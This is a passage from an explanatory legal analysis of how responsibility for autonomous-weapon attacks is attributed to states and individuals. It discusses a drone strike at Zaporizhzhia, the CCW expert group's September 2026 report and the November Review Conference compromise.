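Her main reply is that attribution never required causation. Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist whose reports shaped the Commission's rules, held that assigning conduct to a state is a legal operation and has nothing to do with natural causes. Armed forces are organs of their state, so their attacks are the state's attacks, whatever weapons they use. The First Additional Protocol reinforces this by making a party to a war responsible for *all* acts of the members of its armed forces.

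The two lawyers agree that the state should answer, but their approaches can lead to different results. Boutin would also attribute to the state what the weapon does beyond its instructions. Gaeta points out that the rule Boutin uses for this, Article 7, covers only officials and others who exercise the state's authority, not those who merely work under its direction. So if lawyers treated the drone like a militia, a state might try to disown an unintended engagement by arguing that the drone had exceeded its orders. The state would not have that excuse under Gaeta's approach, which is a good reason to prefer her approach. She calls doubts about attribution "a dangerous intellectual exercise", because a state could hide behind software that nobody can explain.

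On this analysis, the Zaporizhzhia strike was Russia's act, assuming members of its armed forces launched the drone. Ukraine would still have to show that the attack broke a rule. Some lawyers think targeting rules implicitly permit honest and reasonable mistakes. Gaeta denies that the ban on attacking civilians does. Even if those lawyers are right, a state that pleads mistake must point to somebody who held a reasonable but false belief. Russia could hardly cite a belief about the people by the wall, since no one knew of them. It would have to show that the drone's users had good grounds for trusting it to clear the building.

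### What the governments agreed in September 2026

While lawyers debated how existing law applies, governments were drafting an instrument on these weapons. They met as a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms considered indiscriminate or excessively harmful. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report by consensus. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding.

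The group's working draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), placed the obligations of the law of war on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and added that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". It also tied accountability to a responsible chain of human command. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting that the adopted report includes measures on responsibility and accountability, according to an automatic transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

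The great powers do not seem to dispute this much. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the American position is that accountability stays with commanders, operators and those who design or approve the systems. States disagree about how much control people must keep. The adopted text "affirms that human control and judgment are required for compliance with international law", according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Russia accepts human control but wants each state to choose its form. Reuters reports that Washington sought flexibility over human judgment. An automatic United Nations transcript records Turkey's statement that the adopted phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control over every phase of a weapon's use.

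If Gaeta is right, a user who gives up control of a weapon still directs the attack, so supporters of a stronger rule overstate the matter when they argue, as they often do, that without control there can be no responsibility. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) makes this argument for a coalition of campaigners, and according to another United Nations transcript, one delegation told the group that control is needed to determine who is legally responsible for a war crime. Control does add knowledge. Someone who has limited a drone to one field for ten minutes, and has seen it tested, knows roughly what she is doing, and a court can hold her responsible for it.

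Some of the late cuts matter for prosecutions. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development. A prosecutor would need records of a weapon's reliability to show that a user knew the risk. But In den Bosch said that the report still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. Castellanos-Jankiewicz complains that the text gives no responsibility to the companies that build these systems.

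The text would probably cover the Zaporizhzhia drone. A few hours before the group adopted the report, In den Bosch explained that a system still qualifies as a lethal autonomous weapon if people set a category of target and the system determines which objects within it to attack. He contrasted this with people identifying a specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular formation. Russia could argue that the tanks at one gas station are such a group. But In den Bosch also said that the definition depends on what a system can do, so a drone that can choose targets within a category would seem to qualify regardless of how its users employed it that evening.

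Falling under the definition would not make the drone unlawful. The December draft asked states to ensure that people could deactivate such weapons in time *and/or* that the weapons had a mechanism such as self-destruction, so a drone with no radio link could have satisfied that measure with a self-destruct timer. The draft also banned weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, which is a more serious problem for a drone that might fail to clear an apartment building.

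The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two rules that would have been much simpler to apply. States would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as radars and warships. These objects stay military, whereas a bus that carries troops in the morning may be civilian again by the afternoon. The ban would have covered the drones reportedly used at Bakhmut, and the restriction would have covered the Zaporizhzhia drone, since a propane tank is military only through its use, if at all. The draft report of July 2026 contained neither rule, although earlier drafts had included the restriction.

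### The Review Conference

The parties to the Convention met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Russia and the United States argued that existing law is enough. Others wanted new rules to close supposed gaps in accountability, as In den Bosch had told Reuters in a report carried by ThePrint. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Because the Convention works by consensus, a single objection can block a decision.

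Early on 21 November the conference settled on a compromise. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

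The mandate does not change the legal position of the users at Zaporizhzhia. A future treaty would not normally make past conduct criminal, so any court that tries them will have to apply the law in force when they launched the drone. Its judges would have to decide for themselves whether knowingly risking other people's lives counts as intent.
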